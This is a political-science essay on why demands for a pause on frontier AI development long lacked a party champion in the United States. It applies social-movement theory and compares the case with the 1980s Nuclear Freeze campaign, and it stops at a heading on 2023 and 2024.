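# Why demands to pause AI have lacked a political party, and whether that is changing

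## What political opportunity is and what a movement wants from a party

A pause on AI would halt the development of systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The demand reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In polls since then, majorities of Americans have said AI is moving too fast. Yet for more than three years, neither major party called for a halt. Democrats in Congress began to back one in September 2026, but in early December it was still unclear whether their party would follow.

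The history of nuclear power suggests that a popular position can go without a political champion, even though politicians want votes. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparison of public opinion, protest and Green parties across countries, argues that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to bring about anti-nuclear policy. Scholars of social movements have argued for fifty years about what else is needed, and many of them look for it in the political system around the movement.

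### Four demands

Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may want any of four policies. A politician can support one of them and oppose the rest, so it matters which demand the parties ignored.

A pause stops the training of new frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones, and leaves existing systems running. It ends on a set date or once someone shows that its conditions have been met. A ban on superintelligence prohibits building AI that exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. Companies could keep building better models below that threshold, so the ban's effect depends heavily on who sets the threshold and how anyone would know that a company was about to cross it. Some campaigns want the ban instead of a pause, and some want both.

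Safety rules let AI development continue. They may require companies to test their models, publish their plans or report accidents, but a company that complies can build what it likes. Someone who thinks a pause is reckless or impossible can therefore favor them. A data center moratorium halts construction of the buildings that house AI's computers. Enough moratoriums would presumably slow AI by limiting its computing power, though a company blocked in one county can try the next. Residents may also want a moratorium because of electricity bills or noise, without having any opinion about superintelligence.

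So a senator who is "for regulating AI" does not necessarily support a pause, and may oppose one. The political system can also be open to one of these demands and closed to another. A county board can block a data center, but only a national government could order a country's AI companies to pause, and a lasting pause would probably need other governments too. Research on nuclear power supports the distinction. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared anti-nuclear movements in 18 industrialized countries before the Chernobyl accident and found that the political opportunities that mattered varied with the movement's goal.

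### Partly open systems

A political opportunity structure is the set of features of a political system that make it easier or harder for a movement to form, grow and win. The political scientist Peter Eisinger brought the idea into the study of protest. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), the working version of a 1973 article, he argued that what groups do depends partly on what they have and partly on "the openings, weak spots, barriers, and resources of the political system itself."

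Eisinger compared two hypotheses about protest in cities. The first is that people protest because they lack access to the political system, so the most closed cities should see the most protest. The second is that protest peaks in cities that are partly open. In a fully closed system, protest looks useless or dangerous, and in a fully open one, people have easier ways to get what they want. In between, groups have won a little influence and can see that the authorities might give way, but change comes more slowly than they have come to expect.

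Eisinger's assistants read six months of local newspapers from 1968 in 43 cities of between 100,000 and a million people. They found 120 protests aimed at city governments, schools, police and the like. Eleven of the 17 cities with a mayor-council government had three or more protests, compared with eight of the 26 cities run by an appointed manager. Eisinger counted the mayor-council cities as more open because mayors, unlike appointed managers, have to please voters. Black residents also protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common where few people held managerial jobs, which Eisinger took as a sign that few people had the skills needed for power. Since protest was associated with signs of both openness and closure, Eisinger concluded that it peaks in cities between the two extremes.

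The evidence is weaker than the idea's later fame suggests. Form of government accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in protest among the cities. The data are also a single snapshot, so they cannot show a system opening up over time, which is central to the hypothesis. One of Eisinger's simpler counts remains useful. Officials met or spoke with the protesters in 58 percent of cases but made concessions in only 15 percent.

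Other researchers kept adding features to the concept, and the sociologist Doug McAdam tried to cut it back to a list on which most of them could agree. McAdam (1996), in *Conceptual Origins, Current Problems, Future Direction*, settled on four dimensions:

- access, or how open the institutions of government are to newcomers;
- the stability of the alignments among elites that hold a political order together;
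- the presence of elite allies, people with office, money, expertise or moral authority who take up the movement's demand;
- the state's capacity and inclination to repress.

The stability of the governing coalition is the least obvious of these. Members of a stable coalition have little need of new supporters, but when it starts to break up, some of them seek out causes and voters they used to ignore.

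Political institutions also vary between countries, and *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) used that variation in something close to a natural experiment. Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany all had movements against nuclear power. Case studies found the same kinds of activists in each country, opposed at first by very similar alliances of industry and officials. The movements still fared differently, and Kitschelt looked for the reason in each country's political institutions.

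*Political Process Approach* (Honda 1997) sets out Kitschelt's scheme. States are more open to demands if many parties compete, if the legislature is independent of the executive, if interest groups are many and loosely organized, and if there is a workable way to build a coalition around a new demand. States are strong if they can carry out what they decide, which depends on centralized administration, control over the economy and courts that do not get in the way. Sweden was open and strong, so activists worked through official channels and won both access and policy changes. France was closed and strong, and activists there fought the state and got little. West Germany was closed and weak, and Kitschelt expected confrontation and small gains there as well. The United States was open and weak, so activists gained access easily but won few changes in policy. Kitschelt notes that activists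 went to court in both the United States and West Germany, but no appeals court in either country had ever permanently revoked a license to build or run a nuclear plant.

If the scheme is right, American advocates of a pause should expect many hearings and few laws. A weak state also works against them, whereas it helped the anti-nuclear movement. When a government struggles to carry out its own nuclear program, the resulting delays are a partial win for the program's opponents. But the government itself has to enforce a pause, against rich companies, for as long as the pause lasts.

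Honda reports that Kitschelt's critics found his scheme too static, because fixed institutions cannot explain why a movement grows in one year and shrinks in another. The objection applies strongly to AI, since the American constitution and electoral system were the same in 2026 as in 2023. Any change in the parties over those years must have come from something that changes faster, such as elite alignments and allies.

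### The charge of hindsight

Critics have also questioned whether the concept explains anything. In *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, Goodwin and Jasper (1999) argue that if "opportunity" means anything that affects people's chance to act together, then the claim that movements need opportunities is true by definition and teaches us nothing. They also argue that a short list like McAdam's fails to explain actual movements, so researchers quietly add to it. Contributors to the same book in which McAdam proposed the four dimensions added the legitimacy of the state, the international environment and several other things. A study of the American movement against intervention in Central America even counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although his policies were what angered the activists.

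Goodwin and Jasper also had counterexamples, including the gay rights movement. It took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, just after Richard Nixon's election had ended a long period of liberal dominance. McAdam himself conceded that opportunities seemed to be shrinking at the time. People often mobilize because they feel threatened. On this view, elite alliances are choices that politicians and activists make, so calling them structures misleadingly suggests that they are fixed.

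Another problem, noted by the sociologist Ruud Koopmans, is that the same variable, such as repression or a left-wing government, encourages protest in some studies and discourages it in others. Tarrow (1999) replied in *Paradigm Warriors* that the critics had caricatured a varied body of research. He may be right, but the way to answer the charge that researchers label opportunities after the fact is to define them in advance and then look for them.

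In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (2004), Meyer and Minkoff studied the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985. They measured three outcomes: the number of protests each year, the number of new organizations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights. They also separated two ways an opportunity might work. A structural change, such as a rise in black voter registration, alters a movement's chances whether or not activists notice it. A signal, such as a president mentioning civil rights in the State of the Union address, works by encouraging the activists who see it.

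In the structural models, years with a Democratic president had more protest, more new organizations and more money for the commission. Few other variables were consistently associated with all three outcomes. When funding for civil rights rose, protest fell. Each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 15 percent less protest, which the authors interpret as a sign that people who gain political access have less need to protest. These estimates are fragile because the models include many variables but only 31 yearly observations, and many of the variables made no clear difference. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) used a longer series and found evidence that divided government, in which the parties share power, expanded opportunities.

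Meyer and Minkoff's most durable contribution is their insistence on asking what a political opportunity is an opportunity for. They cite Meyer's earlier work on the American movement against nuclear weapons, which drew its largest audiences when government policy was most hostile and activists were least likely to get the policy they wanted. The conditions that help a movement draw crowds can therefore be the opposite of those that give it influence in Congress.

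### What would count as evidence on AI

To avoid the problem that Goodwin and Jasper describe, an analysis has to define the list of political opportunities and the outcome in advance. McAdam's four dimensions can serve as the list. The outcome here is a partisan home, meaning a party that adopts the pause in its platform, defends it in elections and devotes legislative time to it. Marches, petitions and friendly remarks from individual politicians are separate outcomes.

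Political opportunity theory gains support if politicians start backing a pause after an alliance among elites breaks, a powerful ally appears or an election shifts power, while public opinion stays about the same. It also gains support if the first politicians to back a pause had already fallen out with their party's leaders or the AI industry, and if the proposal gets further in countries where electoral rules let small parties into parliament.

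The political opportunity explanation fails if a party takes up the pause while the old political alignments remain intact, simply because voters became much more frightened or an AI system did something terrible. It also fails if political splits multiply and the movement gains allies year after year, but no party takes up the pause. An opening that nobody would have recognized before a politician used it should not count as evidence for or against the explanation.

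These changes are hard to disentangle because they arrive together. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, which could have worried voters, divided elites and driven scientists to speak out all at once. In that case, the technology would be the original cause and the new allies an intermediate one. The order of events helps somewhat, but it cannot fully settle the question for one country over less than four years.

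### Why a party might leave a popular issue alone

Even when a political opportunity exists, a party needs a reason to take up a movement's demand, and research on voting suggests why popularity alone may not be enough. Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that candidates try to make elections about the problems their own party is known for solving. The study compared news reports, voters' accounts of the most important problems and their votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates did stress different problems, and the problems on voters' minds influenced their choices beyond what the standard predictors explained.

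A party with no reputation on AI has little to gain from raising it, because doing so takes time away from subjects on which voters already trust the party. A party can still claim an issue that voters don't yet associate with any party, but it has to do the work before it benefits.

To find out whether a party owns an issue, pollsters usually ask which party is best able to deal with it. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, pointed out that this question measures perceived competence and misses association, which is whether the issue brings the party to mind. A voter might think of the Greens whenever the environment comes up and still prefer that a larger party run the ministry. *Measuring issue ownership with survey questions* reports an experiment with different wordings in which answers about competence depended heavily on whether people agreed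 with a party and liked it generally. Answers about association depended on this less. A poll that shows Democrats trusting Democrats on AI and Republicans trusting Republicans has therefore probably measured ordinary party loyalty. It would be better evidence of ownership if independents, and some of the other party's voters, named the same party when asked who cares about the dangers of AI.

A party can also change what its voters think through party cues, which are signals from its leaders about what position to take on an issue. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the classic account of how these cues work. People who follow politics closely receive more political messages. People accept or reject each message, and rejecting one takes some knowledge, because they have to notice that it comes from the other side. When a pollster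 calls, they answer from whichever ideas they have accepted come to mind. The most attentive citizens are therefore the likeliest to share the leaders' view when both parties' leaders agree, and they split furthest along party lines when the leaders disagree.

For most of the time since 2023, voters heard few such cues about a pause. The majorities in the polls may therefore be large but weakly committed. People may answer sincerely, perhaps drawing on a news story or a film, and then vote on something else. A party that took up the pause would give its own supporters a reason to care about it, but it would also give the other party's most attentive supporters a reason to object.

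### What a party gives and what it asks

A party's most valuable offer to a movement is probably time on the legislative agenda. In Congress, the majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor, and a bill they dislike can sit in committee until the session ends. A party also has donors and staff, and its candidates can hold voters' attention for months by repeating the same demand in hundreds of races, which no protest group can match. A legislator who backs a pause alone may face a well-funded opponent at the next election, but a party that has adopted the demand has reason to spend money defending that legislator.

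Goodwin and Jasper quote the political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi as saying that a powerful ally brings resources but may also reduce a movement's independence and threaten its stability in the long run. Closeness to the authorities can alienate the people the movement depends on. A party may ask activists to soften the demand until its moderates can accept it, or to keep quiet about it until after an election. It may want them to campaign for candidates who have done nothing for them. It may also expect loyalty on unrelated issues, which is awkward for a movement with supporters in both parties.

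Meyer and Minkoff note that presidential campaigns can draw activists away from their issue and into work for candidates, although in their structural model more new civil rights organizations also formed in election years. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, whose supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons, faced the risk of losing activists to candidates' campaigns when Democrats took up its demand.

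In the spring of 2023 no party was offering advocates of an AI pause such a bargain. McAdam's four dimensions of political opportunity roughly explain why, though one of them, repression, explains little here. As Goodwin and Jasper observe, movements of people with full citizenship rights rarely face the routine repression that the theory assumes.

| Dimension | The question for a pause | United States, early 2023 |
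|---|---|---|
| Access | Can advocates get a hearing, a bill or a vote? | Partly open. Any member of Congress could introduce a bill. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate and the White House, so a law needed both parties. |
| Stability of elite alignments | Are the elites who favor rapid development divided? | Stable. Members of both parties had voted for subsidies to chip makers in 2022, and leaders in both treated AI as a contest with China. |
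| Elite allies | Who with standing supports a halt? | Strong in science and technology, weak in office. The best-known signers of the March letter included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. |
| Repression | Does the state punish advocates? | Low. Advocates could publish, organize and march freely. |

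## The Nuclear Freeze campaign and the Democratic Party, 1980 to 1987

In the 1980s, a movement with a comparable demand did win a party's support, for a year or two. The Nuclear Freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In polls, about 70 percent of Americans agreed. The House of Representatives spent seven weeks on the idea, and in 1984 the Democrats put it in their platform. But the two governments never agreed to a freeze, and by 1987 the campaign had weakened so much that it merged with an older peace group.

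### A halt that most Americans could accept

The campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher who had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. Several of these groups already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Forsberg urged a meeting of activists to demand a halt by both superpowers instead. She told them that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you," according to the historian Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

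In April 1980 Forsberg's research institute and three peace organizations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." She argued that because the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, a halt would leave neither country behind, and negotiators could then move on to deep cuts. Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, also drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. They meant to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last.

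Supporters in western Massachusetts were less patient than the campaign's leaders and, to the leaders' dismay, put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, on the same day Reagan was elected president.

The leaders tried hard to keep the movement respectable. At their first national conference, in March 1981, they chose Randy Kehler as coordinator. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War but was good at building consensus. They turned down office space offered by East Coast groups and set up headquarters in St. Louis. Activists then took freeze resolutions to town meetings, city councils and organizations they already belonged to. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze.

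On June 12, 1982, a crowd marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. Wittner puts it at nearly a million people, while Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* gives about 750,000. By either estimate, it was the largest political rally in the country up to that time.

*Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a Congressional Research Service briefing, linked the movement's rapid growth to a spreading belief that nuclear war was becoming more likely. The Senate had shelved SALT II, the latest arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and Reagan was slow to start new talks. He was also carrying out the largest peacetime increase in defense spending the country had seen, and members of his administration had talked about limited and survivable nuclear war. Large protests in Western Europe may also have encouraged Americans.

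Much of this list consists of threats, which supports Goodwin and Jasper's objection to political opportunity theory. But Reagan's delay left an opening in one sense, because for more than a year his administration had no proposal for controlling strategic weapons to counter Forsberg's.

### The referendums of 1982

Wisconsin voters approved a freeze in September 1982, and voters in eight of nine other states approved related measures in November. By Wittner's count, the freeze was on the ballot that fall in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and lost in one state and three localities. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it. Lowenthal and Freedman, writing a month after the election, counted 25 wins on 28 November ballots, evidently a smaller set. By either count, the campaign won about nine in ten of these contests.

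The margins varied. The freeze received 52 percent of the vote in California, 57 percent in Michigan and 62 percent in Oregon (Ballotpedia, *1982 ballot measures*), 59 percent in Rhode Island (Ballotpedia, *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*), and 66 percent in New Jersey (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*). Massachusetts, Montana and North Dakota also voted yes, and Arizona voted no. The questions also differed. Montana's, for example, opposed placing missiles in the state.

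None of these measures could freeze the nuclear arsenal. California's measure asked the governor to write to federal officials, and New Jersey's was an advisory question that also proposed spending the savings on tax cuts and human services. Voters could support them without giving anything up. In Oregon, a campaign organizer noticed that areas that voted overwhelmingly for the freeze had also voted overwhelmingly for Reagan.

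Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that White House officials had seen the freeze campaign as a threat to their weapons program in Congress and possibly to Reagan's reelection. After the freeze proposal reached the Senate in March 1982, McFarlane chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and told them to travel the country speaking against it. Reagan told Californians in July that a freeze would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail. In November he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. The FBI reported finding no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it, and the government released a version of the report in March 1983.

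The Soviet government did make the accusation easier. Its newspapers praised the American movement, and in May 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed a freeze of his own.

Reagan's campaign against the freeze seems to have had little effect on national opinion. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, almost the same as in 1982. But in California, where Reagan and his officials campaigned in person, the freeze won by less than five points. That result may be a warning that a proposal with wide support in polls can face a much closer vote once someone argues the other side.

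### From 204–202 to 278–149

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, responded with a resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels," which Reagan endorsed that month. Kennedy and Hatfield's supporters wanted to stop immediately because they thought the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, while Jackson and Warner's supporters thought the Soviet Union was ahead in important respects and that the United States had to correct this first.

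Reagan could now say that he too favored a freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that the argument had shifted from whether to freeze to whether the freeze or the reductions should come first. Under Reagan's version, both the United States and the Soviet Union could keep building new weapons until the Soviets agreed to cuts.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the immediate freeze by 28 to 8 in June. On August 5 the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace it with a substitute by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, which called for reductions to equal and much lower levels (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). Accounts of the campaign often call this the vote that defeated the freeze, and it did have that effect. The House then passed the rewritten resolution by 273 to 125. In his statement of thanks, Reagan singled out Samuel Stratton, a New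 York Democrat, along with two Republicans (Reagan Library, 1982). Democrats controlled the House and Republicans held about 192 seats, so the substitute would have needed about a dozen Democratic votes even if every Republican had supported it.

The Democrats gained 26 House seats in the November 1982 election. In December, Congress held up money for producing the MX, a large new missile. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the freeze movement for the vote and wrote that no modern president had previously lost one on an important weapons program.

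The new House took up the freeze again in March 1983. Members rejected an amendment to exempt Reagan's nuclear build-up and another to make the freeze optional, but then got stuck in further amendments and delaying tactics, as NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* describes. The debate took 42 hours on six days. Much of it was about whether the resolution would bind the president, a question its own sponsors had trouble answering. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, quotes the Republican leader, Robert Michel, comparing the resolution to "50 pounds of jello."

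On May 4 the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149, a count that Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* confirms. Its opponents had already changed it considerably. The most important amendment, from Georgia Democrat Elliott Levitas, passed by 221 to 203. It required arms reductions to follow the freeze within a reasonable period that the negotiators would set. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, both sides agreed that this would cancel the freeze if the reductions did not come in time. Republicans had only 166 seats, so more than 50 Democrats must have voted for the amendment.

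Other clauses allowed the United States to keep modernizing and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even after that, each side could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. The freeze would not cover submarines. The resolution was also nonbinding, so a president could legally ignore it.

Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory. Michel told the House that "the pure 'freeze' has lost." Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment but still refused to support the amended resolution (Reagan Library, 1983). Michel was closer to the truth than the vote count suggests. Three weeks later the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile. The freeze had received 278 votes, so at least 80 of the House's 435 members must have voted for both.

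The Republican-majority Senate never accepted even the weak version. On October 31, 1983, it voted 58 to 40 to table Kennedy's freeze amendment, which kills an amendment without a direct vote on it. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* and The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) both give this count. *News In Brief* adds that senators signaled support for Reagan's preferred alternative, a "build-down" that would retire more than one old warhead for each new one. Kennedy tried again on October 5, 1984, a month before the presidential election, by attaching the freeze to a bill on the national debt. He lost 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*.

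### Bishops and evangelicals

Churches gave the freeze much of its respectability. Wittner's list of supporters includes the National Council of Churches, the Catholic Church, the large Presbyterian, Methodist, Episcopal and Lutheran bodies, and the Synagogue Council of America. The main exceptions were fundamentalist denominations.

The American Catholic bishops mattered most, because the Church had seldom opposed the government on the Cold War and Catholics were an important group of swing voters. In a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, the bishops assessed nuclear deterrence in light of Catholic teaching on just war. The administration wanted them to ask for a "curb" on the arms race, but they asked for a "halt" to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, and approved the letter by 238 to 9. NZPA-Reuter noted that the bishops voted a day before the House,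 though most people already expected the House resolution to pass.

Reagan looked for religious allies of his own. On March 8, 1983, he spoke to the National Association of Evangelicals in Orlando, Florida. The speech is famous because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire," a phrase he used in a passage about the freeze. He warned the audience against the temptation of pride, by which he meant standing above the conflict and declaring both sides equally at fault. He asked them to speak out against anyone who would place the United States in a position of "military and moral inferiority."

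The bishops had treated the weapons as the moral problem. Reagan answered that the moral problem was the Soviet government, and that a freeze treating both countries alike was therefore morally wrong. People could follow his argument without knowing missile counts, and ministers could repeat it in sermons. It also reached people who were already moving toward the Republican Party.

The bishops had less influence over Catholic voters than their 238 votes might suggest, since a majority of Catholics voted for Reagan in 1984. Support from religious leaders can make a demand respectable without persuading people to base their votes on it.

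### The platform, the defeat and the merger

By the fall of 1983 the freeze had the support of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, as well as the U.S. Conference of Mayors and more than 370 city councils. Few Democrats running for president wanted to oppose it. Senator Alan Cranston of California made it the center of his campaign and dropped out after the New Hampshire primary. Walter Mondale, who won the nomination, supported the freeze as one of many positions.

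The Democratic Party's 1984 platform included a gradual version of the freeze. Under it, a Democratic president would first seek temporary, mutual halts to the testing and deployment of particular weapons, which would lead to negotiations on a comprehensive freeze. Forsberg had asked for the comprehensive freeze first and further negotiations afterward.

Mondale lost 49 states, including all nine whose voters had approved freeze measures two years earlier. The economy was growing quickly and Mondale had promised to raise taxes, so the loss can't be blamed on the freeze. But Democrats learned from it that 72 percent support for a freeze in the polls brought few votes against a popular president. Reagan had also stopped sounding like a man who might start a nuclear war. He had been saying since April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought."

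The campaign was already in trouble by then. News coverage fell quickly after 1983. Volunteers and donors drifted away after the election, and activists disagreed about whether to keep lobbying or turn to civil disobedience. The party moved away from the freeze gradually. CIA's *Verification Issues on Strategic and Conventional Weapon Systems* (1986) records that a House panel still had a freeze bill before it in May 1986, along with other arms control bills. But House Democrats put more effort into narrower measures. In August 1986 they won a vote to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests if the Soviets also held back. They dropped the measure in October to avoid weakening Reagan before a summit with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

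In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which was founded in 1957. SANE had a national office and dues-paying members, while the freeze campaign was a looser network of local groups. The combined organization renamed itself Peace Action in 1993.

### Absorbed, or successful?

In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, the political scientist David Meyer (1993) sees the movement's end as an example of how American institutions handle dissent, a pattern he traces to James Madison's constitutional design. As in Kitschelt's account of the American fight over nuclear power, a movement can win access, and even a vote, well before it wins anything else.

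The events of 1982 to 1984 fit this account closely. To win a majority, sympathetic members of Congress needed votes from colleagues who wanted to support both a freeze and new weapons, so the sponsors accepted exceptions until the resolution could pass. After the House vote, supporters at home had less reason to march, and reporters had already covered the most dramatic part of the story. Politicians now spoke for the movement, but they had other priorities.

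Meyer and Laschever, in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, distinguish five routes by which a movement becomes part of ordinary politics: individuals, ideas, laws, new government agencies and formal recognition as nongovernmental organizations. The freeze campaign's idea entered a party platform, and its organization became a permanent lobby. But the campaign never obtained a binding law or an agency to carry out a freeze, so little remained in government to sustain the demand after activists stopped campaigning.

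Historians of the movement give it more credit. Wittner argues that protest forced Reagan to change his language and then his policy. The timing is good evidence for the change in language, since Reagan first said that a nuclear war could not be won about a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution. He also told people protesting against nuclear war at that time, "I'm with you." Wittner's other main piece of evidence is what Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, in the fall of 1983. "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," Reagan said, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

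Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) compares the freeze campaign with earlier periods of protest and argues that activists helped push American governments into arms talks. Henry Maar's *Freeze!* (2022) uses White House records to show how much the campaign worried Reagan's staff.

But worry inside the White House does not prove that the freeze was the main cause. Europeans had been pressing Reagan before the American movement reached Congress. Alexander Haig, his first secretary of state, wanted early talks partly because of opinion in West Germany, according to an account on the History News Network. Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles from Europe in November 1981, four months before the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. He also seems to have hated nuclear weapons for his own reasons. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, a former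 government historian and a retired arms control negotiator accepted his broad thesis but disagreed with him on some important points.

The claim is weakest for the treaties. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the first big one in December 1987, after the freeze campaign had merged into another group. Wittner responds that Gorbachev had learned from Western peace activists, met them often and took some of their advice. Gorbachev said something similar, but he was also trying to rescue a failing economy from the cost of the arms race, and he had good reason to be polite to peace activists in the West. Wittner also writes that the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, but this goes too far, because the United States was still putting new Trident missiles on its submarines.

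The movement probably helped bring Reagan to the negotiating table, at least at the margin, but it also lost control of its own demand. Much later, Meyer called the achievements of antinuclear campaigns "modest wins" that took "extraordinary effort." For anyone who hopes a party will deliver an AI pause, it is relevant that the freeze most clearly influenced a president from the other party, who was trying to take the issue away from the freeze's supporters.

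### When a party keeps a movement's demand

*When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), by the political scientist Daniel Schlozman, offers one way to explain why the Democrats dropped the freeze. It compares movements that formed lasting alliances with a party to movements that failed to. Organized labor was an anchor of the Democratic Party from the 1930s, and the Christian Right was an anchor of the Republican Party from the late 1970s. The Populists of the 1890s and the movement against the Vietnam War never formed such an alliance.

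An anchoring group gives a party votes, money and networks of activists that the party could not easily find elsewhere. In return, the group gets a lasting say in what the party stands for, including something close to a veto on the issues it cares about most. Party leaders accept this bargain when they think the group will help them win majorities and when the groups already inside the party can tolerate the concessions. The movement also needs leaders who are willing to bargain and an organization that can deliver supporters at election after election.

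Schlozman did not include the freeze among his cases, but it fails his test fairly clearly. Its activists were mostly people who would have voted Democratic anyway. The rest of its support was broad and shallow, as the 1984 results in the freeze states showed. It had no equivalent of union dues, and its local groups were better at collecting signatures than at punishing a congressman who voted for the freeze in early May and for the MX in late May. The labor federation endorsed the freeze, but some union members built weapons, and unions had many other demands. After Mondale lost, nobody in the party could argue convincingly that keeping the freeze would win the next election, and dropping it did the party little harm.

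The Republicans were in the opposite position. The evangelicals Reagan addressed in Orlando were becoming one of his party's core constituencies. Their churches met every week, and the party needed their support on many issues. The freeze was only one of these, and opposing it strengthened an alliance that both sides wanted for other reasons.

If Schlozman is right, a party's platform is a poor guide to whether it has really adopted a demand. A better test is who would lose something if the party quietly dropped it. That test applies to any alliance between Democrats and supporters of an AI pause, including any that grows out of the ban bill that members of Congress introduced in September 2026.

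### What carries over to AI

Published comparisons between the freeze and AI are few and rough. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes estimates that protest had 20 to 40 percent of the influence on Reagan's shift toward arms talks in the 1980s and 5 to 15 percent of the influence on the treaties that followed. These figures are guesses, and Reagan never accepted a freeze. According to the discussion there, few powerful people supported an AI pause, so protest seemed more likely to raise public awareness than to bring one about. The freeze, by contrast, had the support of two prominent senators from different parties by its second year.

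Forsberg's most important decision was to turn a demand on her own country into a demand on both superpowers, which removed the easiest objection. That approach applies well to AI. The open letter of March 2023 did not propose a treaty, but supporters of a pause can ask for a mutual one. An opponent might reply as Reagan did when he endorsed a freeze that would begin after the arsenals were equal. A president could endorse an AI pause that would begin once the United States had a safe lead over China, and then never declare the lead safe enough.

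Reagan said that a nuclear freeze would lock in Soviet superiority, whereas the fear about an AI pause is that it would throw away an American lead, since most American politicians believe their country is ahead of China. Forsberg could tell both sides that they were about even, which made stopping look fair, but that case is harder to make to a side that thinks it is winning. Soviet praise also hurt the freeze in the United States, and Chinese support could presumably hurt an AI pause in the same way, even though a mutual pause would require it.

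Verifying a freeze was difficult in the 1980s and looks at least as difficult for AI. Lowenthal and Freedman explained that satellites could count deployed missiles fairly well and detect tests of whole systems, but that production was much harder to monitor. Earlier treaties had limited launchers largely because launchers are easy to count. A large data center is also hard to hide, but inspectors would have to tell whether its computers were training a new system or running an old one, which is harder than finding the building.

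The freeze years offer some encouragement. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) date their work with physicists on the other side to the early 1980s. In 1986 Cochran's organization, an American environmental group, placed seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, years before the two governments agreed on how to inspect each other's tests. Scientists who want an AI pause can likewise work on ways to verify one without waiting for a party to adopt it.

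The largest difference between a nuclear freeze and an AI pause is who builds the technology. Private contractors made American nuclear weapons, but the government was their only lawful customer, so it could have frozen the program largely by no longer buying them. A freeze would also have saved money. Lowenthal and Freedman calculated that it would affect at least $14 billion of the $23 billion that Reagan requested for strategic forces in fiscal year 1983, and campaigners could promise to spend the savings on something else. AI companies raise their own money and sell to the public, so a pause would require the government to stop them from doing something profitable. It would produce no savings to spend elsewhere, and investors, employees and customers would all have reasons to object.

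The freeze campaign won over Democrats partly because Reagan, a Republican, was president. They could attack his weapons program without embarrassing a president of their own, and his speeches against the freeze reinforced their voters' support for it. In 2023 and 2024 the president was a Democrat, so any Democrat in Congress who wanted an AI pause had to demand it from the leader of their own party. That obstacle disappeared when Donald Trump took office in January 2025. It could return under the next Democratic president, since many people who had marched against the Iraq war stopped marching after Barack Obama won in 2008.

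## 2023 and 2024: neither party takes up the call to pause AI

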